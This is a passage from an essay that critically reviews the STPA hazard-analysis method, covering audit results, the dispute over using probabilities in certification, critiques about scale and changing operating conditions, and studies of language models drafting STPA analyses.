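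The auditors scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). They gave 57 items a 0, ten a 1, one a 2 and none a 3, and the other two didn't apply. The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6 percent. Its team had used STPA's vocabulary without performing most of the required activities. J3307 didn't exist for most or all of the project, so the score is a poor measure of whether the team followed its instructions, but it indicates how little of the method the team used.

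Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviews and quality checks. By contrast, they mention a US Air Force team that took a course, worked with a facilitator and analysed an AI-flown aircraft before a flight test, all in about one to two weeks. For important projects they recommend certified practitioners, a written plan and formal approval by a lead STPA engineer. These are sensible precautions, but both men also help organisations adopt STPA, so they have a professional interest in the demand for trained people.

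Thomas and Young say the standard helped explain poor results that people might otherwise have taken as proof that "STPA doesn't work". That explanation may well be right in this case, but if supporters blame every poor result on poor execution, no result can count against STPA. Auditors can avoid this problem by using J3307 to score an analysis before they know whether it found the important flaws. If analyses with high scores still miss them, the method is at fault.

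Competent analysts may produce different results. Thomas and Van Houdt report that researchers gave the Rolls-Royce engine control system to several people with standard STPA training, who consistently found the serious flaws. This is encouraging, but the summary includes no measure of how much they agreed about everything else. Two analysts can both find the worst flaw and still draw different control structures, which would matter to a regulator deciding whether an analysis was complete.

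Measuring agreement is also difficult because people can describe the same hazard in different words. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports on software that originally compared language models' analyses by matching names, so it recorded complete disagreement when two models had given the same controllers different names. In later tests, matching by meaning produced agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than matching by shared words. A study of human analysts would also have to account for differences in wording before its agreement figures could be informative.

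### The dispute over probabilities

Aircraft certification rules require any failure that could cause a catastrophe to be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as no more than once in a billion flight hours. STPA doesn't estimate how likely failures are. Critics argue that a regulator therefore can't use it to tell when a system is safe enough, and a manufacturer with 30 loss scenarios and money to fix ten can't use it to decide which to fix first.

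Leveson's reply is that such numbers have no sound basis for software or organisations. The arithmetic of testing supports her. If a system runs for *n* hours without a particular accident, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about

3 / *n*

per hour. To support a claim of one in a billion, engineers would need three billion accident-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to accumulate them, and a significant change to the software would restart the count. Valves and pumps are easier, because engineers can test each part separately and combine the results.

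Numbers for human behaviour have a similar weakness. An expert in the FAA evaluation wanted to challenge their use because they leave out the context in which people act. For example, Boeing's safety rating for the 737 MAX depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, and no calculation based on that rating could correct the assumption if it was wrong.

Leveson also doubts that proving a finished design safe is a good use of effort. By that stage, changes are so expensive that everyone involved wants to find the design safe. She cites the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review concluded that the people who assessed the aircraft's safety had set out to show that it was safe, when they should have been looking for dangerous features.

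STPA's critics have the better argument about prioritizing hazards. In a 2021 MIT thesis, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo proposed ranking STPA's findings in a matrix that replaces the likelihood of an accident with the effectiveness of the measures against it. This helps a manufacturer spot a severe hazard with weak protections. But suppose two hazards are equally severe and have equally weak protections, and one can arise on every flight while the other requires a rare combination of weather and cargo. Most people would fix the more likely one first, but the matrix ranks them equally.

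Analysts can often estimate how frequently a dangerous situation arises without inventing a probability that the software is wrong. For example, airlines know roughly how often pilots abandon a take-off. The estimate for the chemical reactor's freeze rule worked this way. These estimates are good enough for deciding which problem to fix first. A regulator can't use them to conclude that the whole aircraft is safe enough, because they leave out any scenario the analysts missed. A probability calculated from a fault tree leaves out those scenarios too, but its precision makes the omission easier to overlook.

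### Hazards that arise in operation

In *STPD* (2026), Avi Harel criticises STPA for assuming that engineers can identify most hazards and constraints during design, even though the conditions of use keep changing afterwards and AI components may change their behaviour too. Harel also argues that STPA doesn't scale, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A system with 30 on-off variables has more than a billion possible states.

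He wants designers to spend more effort on how people and machines will run the system. They would define a limited set of operating scenarios, each with the modes that every part should be in. The running system would check that all its parts were working to the same scenario and switch to a safe mode if it couldn't tell which scenario applied. One of his examples is a friendly-fire accident in Afghanistan in 2001. A soldier changed the battery in a GPS unit, which then reset and replaced the target's coordinates with its own position.

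A check for mismatched modes might have prevented that accident. So might an STPA, since "the unit gives its own position as the target" is an obvious unsafe control action and loss of power is an ordinary cause to consider. The objection about scale is also weaker than it sounds, because an STPA analyst describes contexts in general terms, such as "while catalyst is in the reactor", and doesn't have to examine every combination of variables. A large system still produces many unsafe control actions that someone has to read.

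Harel's argument about changing conditions is stronger. Before the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, everyone believed that the catalyst couldn't react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors. Tests had originally shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Leveson would deal with this by recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and monitoring them during operation, so that a change in the catalyst would trigger a new test.

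Her approach covers assumptions that somebody wrote down, whereas Harel also wants the system to respond to situations nobody expected. But the system can recognise such a situation only by comparing events with the scenarios its designers defined, so his approach also depends on foresight. He acknowledges that this approach makes the analysis considerably more complex. It would need the same kind of comparative trial as STPA to show whether the extra work is worthwhile.

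### Language models as analysts

STPA involves a lot of repetitive work, such as checking every control action for four types of error. Language models can draft long tables quickly, so several groups have tried using them for this. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM analyses on their own. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format, but both models failed to apply systems thinking or to build on their own earlier answers. The second failure is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before. For example, a loss scenario is of little use if it doesn't explain an unsafe control action from the previous table.

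The study was published in 2025, so its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. It also assigned part of the procedure to a program, which creates a table row for every combination of controller, control action and error type. The model has to fill in each row or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a row, but it can still leave a controller out of the diagram or write something useless in the table.

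With models from five suppliers, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. When a pair of strong models analysed the tool itself, the results covered 18 of the 21 principles for writing an analysis and all eight for running the software. A weaker pair covered 12 of the writing principles and three of the software principles. In a separate test with 20 adversarial prompts, adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

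These results show that the choice of model and instructions matters, but not that the tool finds real hazards. The coverage scores come from a program that searches the text for particular wording, so an analysis can score well by mentioning audit logs in a sentence that makes no engineering sense. A language model that judged the same outputs agreed with this program only modestly (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The developers also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions, which is a useful warning to anyone who relies on a single run of a language model.

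The fertiliser plant suggests a better test. Researchers could give a model the documents from before a plant opened and see whether it finds the flaw that later caused an accident. No account of the accident could have been published, since the model may have read it during training. Experienced human analysts would need to work from the same documents, and the researchers would need to count the false alarms from both the model and the analysts.
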